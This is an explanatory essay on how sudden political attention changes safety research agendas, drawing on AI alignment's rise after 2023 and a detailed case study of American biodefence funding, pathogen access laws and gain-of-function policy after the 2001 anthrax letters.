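# How sudden political attention changes the research agenda of a technical safety field

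## How political attention reaches a research field

A technical safety field studies how a technology or substance can cause harm and how to prevent it. Examples include research on whether a damaged reactor core will stay cool, on anthrax, and on flaws in operating systems. Researchers and a handful of funders normally set the field's research agenda, the problems it treats as worth funding, staffing and publishing on. Political attention, a rise in the time, money and lawmaking that governments devote to a danger, can quickly disrupt this arrangement. Such attention often follows an accident, an attack or a startling new product.

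Alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, is a recent case. Before 2023 it was a small field. Philosophers and mathematicians did much of the early work, at places such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and experiments on neural networks became more common from the late 2010s. Philanthropists paid for most of the research. The largest donor, Open Philanthropy, gave roughly $1 million in 2015 and roughly $80 million in 2021. A few companies, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, paid for much of the rest, and governments contributed little.

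AI safety entered mainstream politics in 2023, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October, and two days later the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Around the time of the summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and does or funds research on their risks.

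### From a parliament to a laboratory

Political attention reaches researchers through money, mandates, rules on access, required measurements, official vocabulary and jobs. A minister's speech does not change what a laboratory does unless it leads to a change in one of these.

Earmarked money is the most visible of these channels, though it seldom arrives in the form politicians asked for. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, the US Congress used a report on its spending bill to request research on the virus. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then issued a call for applications that included a Zika vaccine. But Kyle Myers points out in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) that the call was for countermeasures against a whole range of pathogens. NIH staff told Myers that Congress often backs such requests with phone calls and visits. They also said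 they use targeted calls for their own purposes, mostly to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants, and these priorities dilute the political request.

A government can also change an agency's mandate. The US Department of Commerce's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. According to the German Marshall Fund, the department also shifted the institute's mission from the science of AI safety towards evaluating and enhancing American innovation. The staff may stay after such a change, but new projects have to fit a different purpose. Access and secrecy rules apply to individual researchers. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress restricted who may hold certain pathogens, and microbiologists who could not get approval had to study something else.

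Laws that require measurements create demand for methods. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, obliges large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents. Those developers need someone to devise tests for their frameworks. Political attention can also change a field's vocabulary, which is much easier to do. According to the German Marshall Fund, in March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of the American institute, told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. Hiring changes a field most slowly, but perhaps most deeply. The British institute hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who now work on problems that a government has chosen.

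A later government can cut a budget line within a year and delete a phrase from official documents within a day. Statutes and trained staff are harder to remove, so some effects of a political shock may last longer than others.

### When interest fades

The economist Anthony Downs described how attention fades in "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 essay that Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints at length. Downs argued that public attention to most domestic problems in the United States goes through five stages. In the first, the problem exists, often at its worst, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed. A dramatic series of events then alarms the public, and people become euphorically confident that the country can solve the problem soon. In the third stage, they gradually realise what a solution would require, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements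 that benefit many of them. Interest declines in the fourth stage as some people grow discouraged, others get bored, and another issue begins to alarm the public. In the last stage, the problem remains in what Downs called a "twilight realm of lesser attention", where interest occasionally revives.

For research budgets this implies a surge, then a fall, then a plateau above the old level. The plateau comes from institutions. Programmes and agencies that governments create at the peak almost always outlive it, Downs argued, and his example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, a product of the 1960s War on Poverty that was still running useful programmes in 1972 on far less money than the task required. (Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, so "almost always" has its limits.)

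Downs relied on his own impressions of American politics. Peters and Hogwood tested his idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) by coding 2,071 changes in the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982. Each change was the creation of a body, its abolition, or its replacement by another with a similar task. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas with enough years on both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards than before, much as Downs had predicted. Housing fits less well, because it peaked in the 1940s and, by their counts, the later decades were about as busy as the 1930s. Counts of reorganisations show that the administrative machinery tends to survive, but they don't measure how much research the government paid for.

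Jason Schwartz of the Yale School of Public Health, in remarks reprinted by Quartz, described a pattern in outbreak research in which each outbreak brings a surge of investment, other priorities take over when the outbreak wanes, and the chance to build on the first investment is lost. Research can also suffer when funding levels off after a rise. Congress voted in 1997 to double the NIH budget. After the doubling, the budget stayed relatively flat until about 2017, while equipment became more expensive and the number of scientists kept growing.

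Downs's cycle may not fit a new technology, because he assumed that interest rises and falls while the underlying condition barely changes. AI models have become markedly more capable every few months since 2022, and each advance can cause fresh alarm. Sustained attention to AI would therefore tell us little about whether the cycle exists.

### What a change of direction costs

Political attention may last only a few years, so its effect on a field depends heavily on how quickly researchers can change topics. The best-known estimate comes from Myers, who studied how scientists responded to targeted funding calls from the NIH. Most applicants to the NIH choose their own topic, but in a targeted call the agency names the topic and sets money aside for it. This lets an economist observe which scientists apply and how far the topic is from their earlier work.

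Myers measured distance with text. An algorithm compared the abstracts of each scientist's earlier papers with the wording of the call, and gave extra weight to rare terms that both contained. Myers then modelled the decision to apply. In simplified form, a scientist's expected payoff from entering a call is

V = W(s, p, n) − C(s),

where s is the similarity between the call and the scientist's past work, p is the money on offer, n is the expected number of rivals, W is the expected gain and C is the cost of applying. Scientists apply when V is high enough. Both similarity and money make an application more likely, so their relative strength gives a rate of exchange, namely how many extra dollars make up for a given loss of similarity.

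Redirecting scientists is expensive. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or about $1 million more a year, according to the working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). This is a small shift, which Myers illustrates with a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The projects within one standard deviation of the team's typical next step are all still virology: a dengue vaccine trial in the same animals, a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile.

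Targeted money can still be worthwhile. In the published version, Myers reports that the scientists who pursue these grants are more productive, perhaps by enough to more than cover the extra cost. It is less certain that the change lasts. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, summarises the working paper as finding that the targeted grants raised publications by 16 to 24 percent, but that many researchers went back to their old interests once the award ended. If that holds elsewhere, a short burst of earmarked money produces some papers on the new topic, but few researchers stay with it.

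Changing topics may be unusually expensive for medical laboratories, where a single piece of equipment can cost more than $100,000. A machine-learning researcher who takes up alignment can often keep the same computers and much of the same code. But *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of machine learning during the rise of deep learning, suggests that inexpensive tools don't make a field quick to change. Most researchers kept a 25 to 50 percent overlap with their earlier work, although output per author in that range was below the field's average. Career risk, the time needed to retool and funders' preference for incremental proposals may all have kept them in that range. Previously successful scientists and large, long-standing teams adapted more slowly than others.

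### The pivot penalty

It is hard to get researchers to move to a new area, and the work of those who do move tends to have less impact. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far each of more than 25 million papers departed from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cites with those the author had cited before. They used a similar measure for patents. The further researchers moved, the less impact their work had, in nearly every field and at every career stage, and this penalty has grown over five decades. Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*, reports that just over 7 percent of papers by veterans of a discipline reach the top 5 percent of cited papers, compared with 2 percent of papers by newcomers.

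Hill and colleagues put more weight on knowledge than on reputation in explaining the penalty for changing fields. Papers from large pivots engage weakly with the established literature of the field they enter, so even a fresh idea may come in a form that others find hard to use. Newcomers are also unknown in the field, but this seems a weaker explanation because young researchers, who are unknown everywhere, face the penalty too.

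COVID-19 was a large-scale test of how researchers respond to sudden attention to a subject. In a survey of 2,500 researchers in the United States, Canada and Europe, Myers and his team found that 32 percent had shifted their focus towards the pandemic, according to Route Fifty's *How Science Beat the Virus* (2020). Kellogg Insight's *How Has Covid-19 Shaped Scientists—and the Future of Science?*, which draws on an early version of the pivot study, counts 89,000 COVID-19 papers in 2020 and reports that 67 percent of their authors had no relevant earlier research. Strong interest in the subject helped these papers into better journals, but researchers who switched still had a 61 percent lower chance of a top-5-percent paper than similar authors in the same period who had not, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists face ‘pivot penalty’ for changing research focus* (2025).

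So large a migration is compatible with Myers's finding that scientists would hardly change topics for a million dollars if something other than money moved people in 2020. COVID-19 papers were substantially less likely than others to cite a funding source, and the grants that did exist mostly supported researchers whose earlier work was already close to the subject. The virus had also closed many laboratories, so researchers gave up less by leaving their usual work. Urgency can move researchers before a funding agency issues its first call for proposals, but it does not give them the background knowledge they lack.

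An anonymous reviewer in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praised the data but thought the benefits of pivoting were under-explored, and raised other possible explanations for the pivot penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. Citations are also an incomplete measure of value in a safety field because they measure what other researchers find useful. An outsider's clumsy paper that reveals an overlooked hazard may be very valuable even if it gets few citations. Still, weak knowledge of a field probably harms more than a paper's citations.

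Training new people avoids some of these drawbacks, but it takes years, and beginners who change discipline are also at a disadvantage. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that, at one American institution, applicants to doctoral programmes outside their earlier discipline were less likely to be admitted. For an average-sized pivot, those who enrolled had a 10.7 percent lower graduation rate.

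### Displacement, relabelling and premature standardization

When changing direction is hard, researchers and agencies have easier ways to respond to political attention. One is relabelling, which means describing existing research in a funder's new terms without changing its content. A group that has studied errors in image classifiers for years might call the same experiments "AI safety" when that phrase attracts grants, and "AI security" when it does not. This is sometimes cynical, but the new description is often accurate. The German Marshall Fund recommends something close to it, advising Europeans who want to work with Washington on AI safety to present their efforts as work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy. Agencies relabel as well. Peters and Hogwood quote the standard complaint that government reform moves boxes around while their contents stay the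 same. Relabelling makes research agendas harder to measure, because methods that count words will record a change of wording as a change of direction.

Displacement happens when new work replaces work that would otherwise have been done, rather than adding to it. If a government pays for ten new posts and ten people join the field from finance, the field has grown. If the ten people instead leave university groups that then drop their projects, the new work has displaced old work, and whether that is a loss depends on what was dropped. The pandemic shows how hard displacement is to observe. According to Kellogg Insight, scientists outside COVID-19 research reported 38 percent fewer new ideas than before the pandemic, while those who worked on the virus largely avoided the decline. Displacement could explain this difference, but closed laboratories and small children at home would produce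 much the same figure among scientists who were never drawn to COVID-19 research.

Premature standardization means fixing a method or measure in a standard or law before there is good evidence that it tracks the danger. Suppose a law requires every developer to report its model's score on one particular test of whether the model can help to build a weapon. Companies will hire people who can run the test, and researchers will publish refinements of it. If the score later turns out to be a poor guide to real misuse, adopting a better test will mean changing the statute, contracts and people's training. This is worse in a field where methods are hard to change, because the effort it took to establish the first test has to be repeated to replace it. But until some common measure exists, nobody can compare two products, and each developer can pick the test that makes its own product look best.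 An early standard with known faults may therefore be better than none, provided that somebody has the authority and the budget to revise it.

### The missing comparison

If the number of papers on a danger triples within three years of politicians taking it up, the politicians may not be the cause. Political attention tends to arrive when other things are changing too, and sometimes because they are. Hegde and Sampat's 2015 work on the NIH, as summarised by Myers, found that lobbying by disease groups is a key driver of what Congress asks for, and that these groups lobby more for diseases with a larger burden and better scientific opportunities. Research on those diseases might well have grown without Congress.

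The effect of political attention is especially hard to isolate in alignment, because a chart of papers per year combines it with several other influences. Language models became good enough to be worth experimenting on, and companies hired people to make them behave as intended. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Philanthropic funding fell for a time after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had begun to finance AI safety on a large scale, went bankrupt in November 2022, the same month ChatGPT appeared. Governments also provided money and set up safety institutes. Alignment researchers themselves helped bring about the political attention by writing and signing some of the warnings that put AI on the political agenda.

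To separate them, one needs an estimate of what would have happened without the political shock. A common method, difference-in-differences, takes it from a similar group that the shock missed:

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group).

In a hypothetical example, alignment papers rise from 100 to 300 a year, while papers in a comparable field that politicians ignored rise from 100 to 250. The estimated effect of political attention is then 50 papers a year, not the full increase of 200. This estimate assumes that the two fields would have grown by the same amount without that attention.

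*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) uses this method to study American scientists who had collaborated with Chinese colleagues before relations between the two countries worsened. Relative to the comparison group, these scientists had trouble getting funding, tended to change topics and suffered a sustained decline in citations. Those who stayed closest to their old topics lost more funding than those who moved away. The comparison is good evidence that politics caused the harm, but weaker evidence that changing topics protected anyone, because scientists chose whether to move and those who did may have been more resourceful to begin with.

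A comparison group for alignment is harder to find. Other branches of machine learning used the same new models, but most also drew political interest. Researchers in countries without a safety institute are affected too, because they read the same papers and apply for jobs abroad. Grant competitions offer a better comparison, since an agency that funds alignment research could follow the applicants it narrowly rejected. The grants added little if these applicants do the same work with other money, but probably changed the agenda if they return to unrelated subjects.

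Nobody kept such records for events that happened decades ago, so researchers have to use a cruder check and see whether the change is concentrated in the topics politicians named. If grants for anthrax research jump while grants for research on comparable bacteria stay flat, a general boom in microbiology is a poor explanation.

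## American biodefence research after the 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, just after the attacks on New York and Washington, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. Until then the US government had spent little on civilian biodefence research, meaning research on the germs and toxins an attacker might use and on vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests for them. The Bush administration, with support from both parties in Congress, raised that spending sharply. Much of the research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the National Institutes of Health that funds work on infections and the immune system.

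The institute set out its budgets and grant counts in NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), a reply to critics.

| Fiscal year | Biodefence budget ($ million) | Other research budget ($ million) | Biodefence project grants | Other project grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 82 | 3,168 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 190 | 3,398 |
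| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 887 | 3,280 |

Biodefence grew from 2 percent of the institute's budget in 2001 to 39 percent in 2005. Over the same period, the number of biodefence project grants rose ninefold, while the number of other project grants rose by about 1 percent. Growth so concentrated in one subject is strong evidence that politics caused it. The 2005 grant counts are estimates, and the 2003 biodefence budget excludes $371 million for buildings.

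According to NIAID, the administration had already decided that the biodefence money would go to the NIH, the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security. *Postal Anthrax Aftermath*, in Scientific American, cites an anonymous scientist who said that the administration had demanded an ambitious goal from NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, and that Fauci accepted it to keep the work from going to either department. In October 2002 Fauci promised that within ten years the institute would produce a vaccine, a drug and an adjuvant drug for each of about two dozen diseases that an attacker might spread. Many experts thought this unrealistic.

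### From a threat list to a research agenda

In February 2002 NIAID began to convene panels of scientists from universities, companies and government agencies to work out which experiments laboratories should do on the organisms listed as dangerous. The institute drew on their advice and on talks with other agencies to write a strategic plan and two research agendas. One agenda covered Category A agents, which pose the gravest threat to human health and include the causes of smallpox, anthrax, botulism and plague. The other covered Category B and C agents, which are harder to deploy or less likely to cause widespread harm.

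This ranking put an organism's potential as a weapon ahead of the number of people it was already killing. Anthrax, a very rare disease in the United States, was at the top. NIAID then called for research proposals on the listed agents, set aside money for the work and had special panels at the institute judge the applications. Scientists could also propose their own biodefence projects, which the NIH assessed alongside other applications in its ordinary peer review.

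The list soon grew to more than 50 organisms and came to include influenza, the SARS virus, drug-resistant tuberculosis and common causes of food poisoning such as *Salmonella* and *Listeria*. The longer list made it much easier for scientists to respond. Myers's work on switching costs suggests that few bacteriologists would have moved to anthrax for the money alone, but somebody who already studied *Salmonella* could apply without changing subject. The awards for 2004 imply that about a quarter of applications to NIAID for project grants that year were for biodefence, although biodefence had made up only 3 percent of its project grants in 2001.

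From 2003 NIAID funded regional centres of excellence, groups of universities that shared equipment and training. There were eventually 11, with nearly 500 lead researchers at almost 300 institutions. Most of these researchers were new to biodefence, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Birmingham (2003), in *The growing pains of biodefense*, reported a worry that inexperienced reviewers were giving money to inexperienced applicants. Ariella Rosengard of the University of Pennsylvania, one of only two researchers in the United States known to have worked on a true smallpox protein before September 2001, was rejected for a biodefence grant. Her rejection shows that prior expertise did not guarantee funding, but it is weak evidence of poor reviewing, since good applications fail in every competition.

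The choice of organisms was also risky, because a list drawn up in 2002 was bound to reflect the weapons that people already knew about. The National Academies later warned that biodefence research was focusing too strongly on the listed agents, because an attacker could use engineered organisms or chemicals that disrupt the body's own signals.

### The open letter of 2005

By 2005 many microbiologists had concluded that the expansion of biodefence research was taking money from their own field. Altman, Bassler and colleagues (2005) made this case to the director of the NIH in *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, published in *Science*. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter, and 758 scientists signed it. The signatories had all received NIH grants or served on committees that award them in bacteriology and mycology, according to California Healthline's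 *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. They therefore knew the field well but had an interest in its budget.

The signatories compared grants from 1996 to 2000 with grants from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned the favoured bioweapons agents rose about fifteenfold, from 33 to 497. Grants for bacteria that serve as models of how cells work and have no link to biodefence fell 41 percent, from 490 to 289. Grants for other disease-causing microbes outside biodefence fell 27 percent, from 627 to 457. The signatories argued that money, institutions and investigators were leaving work of high importance to public health for work of low importance.

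Some signatories also objected to how politicians had made the choice. David Toczyski, a cancer researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, told the university's news service that redirecting funds for political reasons did not serve the NIH's mission. His colleague Carol Gross, a bacteriologist, said the new incentives had made it very hard for young people to enter the field.

NIAID replied within two weeks and rejected almost everything. The reply made four main objections:

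- The signatories had taken their figures from four of the NIH's review panels, but 21 panels had handled NIAID's grants in bacterial physiology in 2000 and 30 did so in 2004.
- They had searched the text of grant abstracts for keywords in a database that the NIH never designed for such comparisons. More abstracts contained the word "plague", for example, than there were grants to study the plague bacterium.
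- Their later period was eight months shorter than the earlier one, so it would contain fewer grants even if nothing had changed.
- The biodefence money was new. Without it the NIH would have received about $1.5 billion less in 2003, and other research would have received nothing extra.

A second letter to Zerhouni, from 77 researchers on the NIH's own staff, criticised the agency but avoided blaming biodefence, according to The Scientist's *NIH scientists criticize agency*. Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers of both letters.

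### Checking the figures

The two periods do differ in length, but this explains only part of the fall. The earlier period covers 60 months and the later one about 52, so at the old monthly rate the NIH would have awarded about 13 percent fewer grants in the later period. Scaling the later counts up to 60 months gives about 333 grants for model bacteria and 527 for other disease-causing microbes, which reduces the falls from 41 and 27 percent to 32 and 16 percent. The same correction makes the increase in biodefence grants slightly larger.

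Counting grants from only four panels is a more serious problem. When the NIH sends applications to a new panel, a count based on the old ones misses the resulting grants, and the number of panels was growing just as biodefence expanded. NIAID showed that its total grants in bacterial physiology across all panels rose once the new money arrived. But that total includes grants for the physiology of anthrax and plague bacteria. The signatories' complaint was that grants for harmless model bacteria had fallen, which could have happened even as the total rose.

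Budgets are the best evidence for NIAID's side. Between 2001 and 2005, NIAID's funding for research outside biodefence grew by 32 percent. The NIH's whole budget outside biodefence, a rough comparison group, grew by 31 percent. If biodefence had taken money from NIAID's other research, one would expect NIAID's figure to be clearly lower. These totals suggest that the biodefence money was added to the institute's existing funding.

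In one documented exception, the White House budget office told NIAID to pay for the advanced development of a new anthrax vaccine and 25 million doses of it. Fauci had arranged an extra $250 million for this, Birmingham reports, but Congress did not want the NIH to buy medicines and withdrew the money, while NIAID still had to deliver the vaccine. NIAID spread the cost, by then $233 million, over 2003 and 2004, and took half of the 2003 share from AIDS and other research outside biodefence. If the two years carried equal shares, that was about $58 million, a little over 2 percent of the institute's other research budget in 2003. NIAID freed the money by shortening grants by six months. This displaced other research and angered AIDS researchers, whose cause two members of Congress took up, but the amount was far too small to account for the falls in the open letter.

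The table of project grants is harder to interpret. Grants outside biodefence rose to 3,478 in 2003, then fell by 6 percent to 3,280 in 2005. NIAID blamed rising costs per grant and a flattening budget. Its figures support this explanation, since spending on these grants rose by 9 percent over the same two years while their number fell. The end of the doubling of the NIH budget in 2003 would have put pressure on grant numbers even without the anthrax letters. Grants outside biodefence fell from 97 percent of all NIAID project grants in 2001 to 79 percent in 2005, mainly because NIAID added so many biodefence grants.

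However, the table understates how fast NIAID was shifting toward biodefence. It lists 4,117 project grants for 2004, but NIAID made only 1,161 new awards that year, so most of the listed grants must have begun earlier. Biodefence accounted for 18 percent of the listed grants but 27 percent of the new awards. The table also covers everything NIAID funds, including AIDS, allergy and malaria, so the loss of a few hundred grants in basic bacteriology would barely change the totals, even though it would be a disaster for the people who signed the letter.

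Application success rates from 2004 only weakly support Gross's complaint about young researchers. About 26 percent of biodefence applications succeeded that year, compared with 23.5 percent of others. However, these rates don't show how many researchers had already moved into biodefence or given up applying.

Relabelling makes both sides' numbers less reliable. NIAID acknowledged that it had paid for much of the research on anthrax and plague from general microbiology funds before 2003 and from biodefence funds afterwards. These grants changed category while the laboratories' work stayed the same. This freed money for research on other microbes, as the institute pointed out, but it also means that part of the recorded growth in biodefence research was reclassification. Applicants also had reasons to relabel their work. If a scientist who studied how *E. coli* secretes proteins added a sentence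 about plague to the abstract, a keyword search would count one more bioweapons grant and perhaps one fewer grant for a model bacterium.

NIAID's list of growing programmes has a similar weakness. Between 2000 and 2004 its spending on tuberculosis research rose by 105 percent, on *Salmonella* by 270 percent and on *Shigella* by 560 percent. The signatories had named all three as important to public health and neglected. But biodefence funds paid for part of these increases, and the institute gave percentages without dollar amounts, so the 560 percent rise may have started from a very small sum. The increases are good evidence that the biodefence label covered much ordinary public health research, but weaker evidence about subjects that could not plausibly be labelled biodefence.

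The budgets rule out a large transfer of money from NIAID's other research to biodefence, but they cannot show whether scientists abandoned basic bacteriology. The institute did not really deny that some had. When asked about researchers leaving for biodefence, it answered that fields change and that knowledge would flow in both directions. Somebody would have to follow individual laboratories through those years and read what they published to measure the movement.

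### Rules on who may hold a pathogen

The anthrax letters also led to new laws, but American controls on dangerous germs began with an earlier scare. Morse, who co-chaired the committee that designed those controls, describes the episode in *Pathogen Security* (2015). In 1995 an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post. No law prohibited him from having them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. From 1997, laboratories had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) before sending or receiving anything on the list.

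They did not have to register merely to keep it. When the FBI asked the CDC in 2001 which laboratories held anthrax, the CDC's records were probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had neither sent nor received the bacterium since 1997 did not appear in them. Congress closed the gap with two laws:

- The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose such as research. It also barred certain people from handling select agents at all, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction and citizens of countries that the government regards as sponsors of terrorism.
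- The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 required laboratories to register possession and use as well as transfers. Each person who wants access must submit fingerprints and pass a security check by the Department of Justice, and inspectors may visit the laboratory.

According to Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents*, the government expected the new rules to affect more than 1,500 institutions and to cost each of them between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. Prosecutors enforced the rules early. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a University of Connecticut graduate student who faced prison for keeping anthrax samples he should have destroyed.

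Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act*, tried to measure how the two laws affected research. They collected American papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002 and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the laws do not cover. They divided the number of papers by the research money awarded. The last column below is calculated from their averages, which Morse reports.

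| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Research was becoming more expensive even where the laws did not apply, but the cost of a paper rose about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola relative to *Klebsiella*, which the laws did not cover. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that she attributed the increase to laboratories spending research money on guards, walls and security cameras. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, pointed to slower clearances, saying that hers for the highest-security laboratory had taken about a month in 1998, whereas newcomers now waited six to nine months just to enter the less restricted laboratory where they train for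 it.

The laws are probably not the whole explanation. As Morse points out, the study did not account for the kind of research being funded, and animal experiments in high-security laboratories are very expensive. NIAID was also pushing researchers towards vaccines and drugs, which produce fewer papers per dollar than basic bacteriology. Funding for anthrax had grown many times over in a few years, while *Klebsiella* had no comparable increase, and new laboratories spend heavily before they publish anything. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the laws and the sudden funding. The rise was larger for anthrax than for Ebola, which fits this reading because both organisms were under the same law.

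Other fears about the laws did not come true. Dias and colleagues found that the numbers of papers and authors increased after 2002, and that research did not become concentrated in a few privileged institutions. More organisations took part, and they collaborated more. New researchers entered the field at a higher rate, but more of them also left, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who moved on after their degrees. Dinerstein reported a similar pattern among recipients of targeted NIH grants, many of whom returned to their old interests when the award ended.

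Joint papers between American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola but less common for anthrax. The anthrax decline occurred only in research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. The access laws should have hindered that research least, so they do not explain the decline well. Individual scientists nevertheless reported obstacles, and Hensley had waited nine months for a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier.

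The rules' effect on safety is even harder to judge. Between 2004 and 2010 laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released select agents, and none involved theft. The only confirmed loss was a shipment that the FBI concluded had been accidentally destroyed at a commercial depot. But nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules, and anyone with some training can isolate many of the listed organisms from nature. In one survey that Morse cites, 93 percent of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

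Scientists objected more to the uniformity of the rules. The 2005 version applied the same controls to every listed agent, although some were far more dangerous than others. Many microbiologists could see this fault at once, but the government took five years to begin correcting it. A federal advisory board recommended in 2009 that the list be shortened or divided into tiers, and a presidential order in 2010 led the government to single out 13 agents for the strictest security.

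### More laboratories, more people

The biodefence budget also paid for buildings. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are ranked by biosafety level. At level 4, the highest, researchers wear protective suits and breathe piped-in air. By April 2004 the NIH had announced plans for 20 times as much level 4 space as it already had, and three other departments were planning large laboratories of their own. Nobody had assessed how much the country needed. According to Scientific American, NIAID's deputy director, John La Montagne, said that without such an assessment he could not tell whether the right increase was sixfold or a hundredfold.

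More laboratories meant more places where something could go wrong. Ebright estimated that the number of institutions and people with access to live bioweapons agents had grown 20- to 30-fold, to about 400 institutions and 15,000 people. Morse's count of over 400 registered facilities and 13,171 approved people at the end of 2012 supports those totals. The size of the increase is less certain because, before the 2002 law, laboratories did not have to register the agents they held.

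If each of N laboratories has a small probability p of a serious accident in a year, the expected number of accidents is N × p. When N grows 20-fold, p has to fall by 95 percent to keep that number the same. Better buildings and stricter rules may well have lowered p, but Ebright pointed out that rapid hiring reduces the average experience of the staff, which raises p. In 2007 Keith Rhodes, chief technologist of the Government Accountability Office, told Congress that the country was at greater risk of an epidemic than before, because there were so many more laboratories and nobody was overseeing them properly. Greenberger, in testimony to the Senate, listed recent failures to follow the rules, including one with *Brucella* at Texas A&M University and one with anthrax at the army's laboratories in Fort Detrick, Maryland.

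The investigation of the letters made the expansion look worse. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at Fort Detrick who killed himself as the bureau was about to act against him. He never stood trial, and some scientists still doubt the case against him. If the FBI was right, the attack came from one of the few people already trained to handle bioweapons agents, and it prompted the government to train thousands more. Even before the expansion, about 100 scientists had access to the strain in his care.

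### Gain-of-function research

Concern then moved from who held dangerous germs to what researchers did with them. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger property, such as making a virus spread more easily, so that scientists can anticipate how it might evolve. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets. The dispute over their work continued into 2014, when a series of accidents at federal laboratories alarmed the public. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses and asked researchers to pause those already under way.

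The pause lasted three years. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services issued rules for deciding whether to fund such experiments. Klotz and Koblentz judged the rules reasonable but in need of strengthening. COVID-19 and the suspicion that it had come from a laboratory in Wuhan renewed politicians' interest in the subject. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a policy that was broader than the 2017 rules but narrower than an earlier proposal (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024).

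That policy never took effect. Universities had prepared to apply it from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it within 120 days and to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The NIH began suspending projects that summer. Reason (2025) noted in September that the deadline had passed without a new policy. Researchers did not learn what the government considered dangerous until July 2026.

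*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, including making an organism more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist useful treatments, changing which species it can infect and recreating an extinct organism. The government will not fund an experiment that is meant to produce such an outcome, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. Experiments that only might produce one need approval. The researcher first writes an assessment of the project, a committee at the university weighs risks against benefits, and a single national board then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Researchers who fail to recognise and report a dangerous result can lose their federal funding and the right to apply for more for up to five years.

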